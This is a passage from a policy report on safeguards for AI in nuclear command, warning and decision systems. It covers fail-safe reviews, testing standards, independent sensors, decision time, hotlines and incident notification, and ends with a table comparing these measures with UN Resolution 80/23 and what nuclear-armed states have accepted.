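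In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a narrower bill to prohibit federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Such a law needs no foreign agreement, and Congress can question officials about it, but foreign governments would have to trust the officials' answers.

### Reviews, tests and independent sensors

In a fail-safe review, a government asks experts to search its own nuclear forces for ways that an accident, a false warning or an intruder could lead to nuclear use. Su and colleagues cite an American review from 2022 and want future ones to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. The main advantage is that reviewers can see secret systems without showing them to a rival. Other states would learn little except that the review took place, unless the government published a summary.

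Reviewers who examine one country's systems may also miss dangers that arise between two countries. In the hypothetical border crisis described earlier, each side's software might have passed its own review, because the trouble came from how each reacted to the other. Su and colleagues suggest that states that already cooperate on strategic matters develop a common method for assessing AI risks, which might catch some of these cases.

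Testing standards would specify what a model must do before a command may use it and when the command must retest it. Su and colleagues think regulators could impose stricter standards on nuclear systems even in secret, much as the EU's AI Act places heavier duties on riskier civilian systems. If the government published the standards, outsiders would know what it claims to measure, but not the results or whether the tests resembled a real crisis.

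Su and colleagues also mention a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a promise that technology companies made in 2024. In a warning centre, shutting down the AI would be safe only if officers could still read the sensors themselves. If they had lost that skill, they might be unable to assess a threat during a crisis. A good standard would therefore also test the officers without the software.

Having two independent sources of warning is an old safeguard that AI makes more important. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

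Other states can see large radars and track satellites, so they can judge fairly well whether a rival has two kinds of sensor. They cannot see whether one AI model processes the data from both. As the earlier false-alarm calculation showed, sharing a model could undo much of the benefit of a second sensor. Some governments also cannot use this safeguard. Most nuclear-armed states have no early-warning satellites of their own, and a second sensor is of little use if there is no time to consult it.

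### More time to decide

A fixed minimum time for a nuclear decision is hard to set because warning times vary with geography. Russia and the United States would have up to half an hour before a ballistic missile arrived, while Pakistan reportedly had less than a minute to judge the Indian cruise missile in 2025. A one-hour minimum would prevent Russia and the United States from launching before the enemy's warheads arrived, so the debate over a minimum time is really about whether to plan for launch on warning at all.

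Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for a prompt counterattack. Sethi wants people to be able to slow the process at every stage. She cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade gave both sides time to find a political solution. India's yearly resolution on lower alert levels has the same purpose.

A state can build in a delay before launch by storing warheads away from their missiles. This would protect against a false alarm whatever its cause, and foreign satellites might notice lorries bringing the warheads back. But in a crisis, two rival states might race to put their warheads back, and each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Submarines are a further problem because their missiles normally carry warheads at sea.

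India argues for lower alert levels, but its own forces may be moving towards higher ones. Su and colleagues report that India now keeps some Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allow crews to attach the warheads in advance. Some analysts see this as a step towards launch on warning. India could reply that launching these missiles still requires an order from its political leaders, but the change makes its case less convincing.

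### Notifying, calling and explaining

Incident notification means telling other states about a malfunction before they misread it. UNIDIR and Arguello recommend it for military AI. Su and colleagues suggest agreements on behaviour, modelled on the 1972 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union on avoiding incidents at sea. Such agreements could, for example, require an uncrewed submarine to keep its distance from another state's missile submarines, but they would not restrict the software itself.

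A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a useful precedent for warning systems. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement could cover an AI error without a new treaty. However, officers would first have to realise that something was wrong, and the other side would learn only what they chose to disclose.

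Embarrassment can also delay an explanation. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile into Pakistan and publicly acknowledged the mistake only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, although it received no explanation until long after the missile landed.

A hotline lets one government ask another what is happening. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963, and Su and colleagues mention another for cyber incidents, agreed in 2013. They propose similar lines for military operations involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. Senior Indian and Pakistani officers arranged a ceasefire by telephone during the conflict of May 2025, so direct calls can work even between armies that are fighting.

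A hotline call can reveal intentions that satellites cannot detect, but the other side has to answer and tell the truth. China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Because AI can be used to fake a voice or video, a hotline also needs secure equipment and a way to confirm who is speaking. A call is too slow for a decision that somebody must make in 30 seconds.

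In an exchange of doctrine, governments tell each other what they allow AI to do and how people supervise it. Kimball's proposed group of experts would give them a regular forum for this. Su and colleagues suggest national declarations, perhaps with the support of the Security Council. These exchanges would take few resources and could prevent some misunderstandings. Governments cannot tell from a written policy what another country's officers do in practice, but they can ask about specific parts of it.

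### What states have accepted

The UN adopted Resolution 80/23, but *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China was not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

| Safeguard | In a UN text | Among nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding AI from some functions | Resolution 80/23 urges policies that stop AI from initiating nuclear decisions | Several promise that humans will decide; no pledge described earlier bans AI from warning or planning |
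| Fail-safe reviews | Not in resolution 80/23 | The United States has carried one out |
| Testing standards | Not in resolution 80/23 | Britain said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive uses |
| Independent sources of warning | Not in resolution 80/23 | The United States describes this as its procedure |
| More decision time | India's yearly resolution supports lower alert levels | India supports it; the United States keeps the option to launch on warning |
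| Incident notification | Resolution 80/23 calls for confidence-building measures but names none | The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 and an Indian–Pakistani one of 2007 cover nuclear accidents |
| Hotlines | As above | The United States and Russia have them, as do India and Pakistan |
| Exchanges of doctrine | Resolution 80/23 urges publication and voluntary reports | Mostly short pledges; India has published an outline of its command structure |

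The measures that bind particular governments are mostly old agreements about accidents and communication. Governments accepted them without letting anyone inspect their command systems, and could probably extend them to AI on the same terms. A state can also adopt independent sensors and fail-safe reviews without a rival's consent, and these reduce its own risk of a mistaken launch whatever the rival does.

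The 2024 Seoul summit on military AI, held outside the UN, produced a document that includes a point on "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it. Pakistan is therefore also on record as supporting human control, but it has not published the procedures its officers would use to exercise it.
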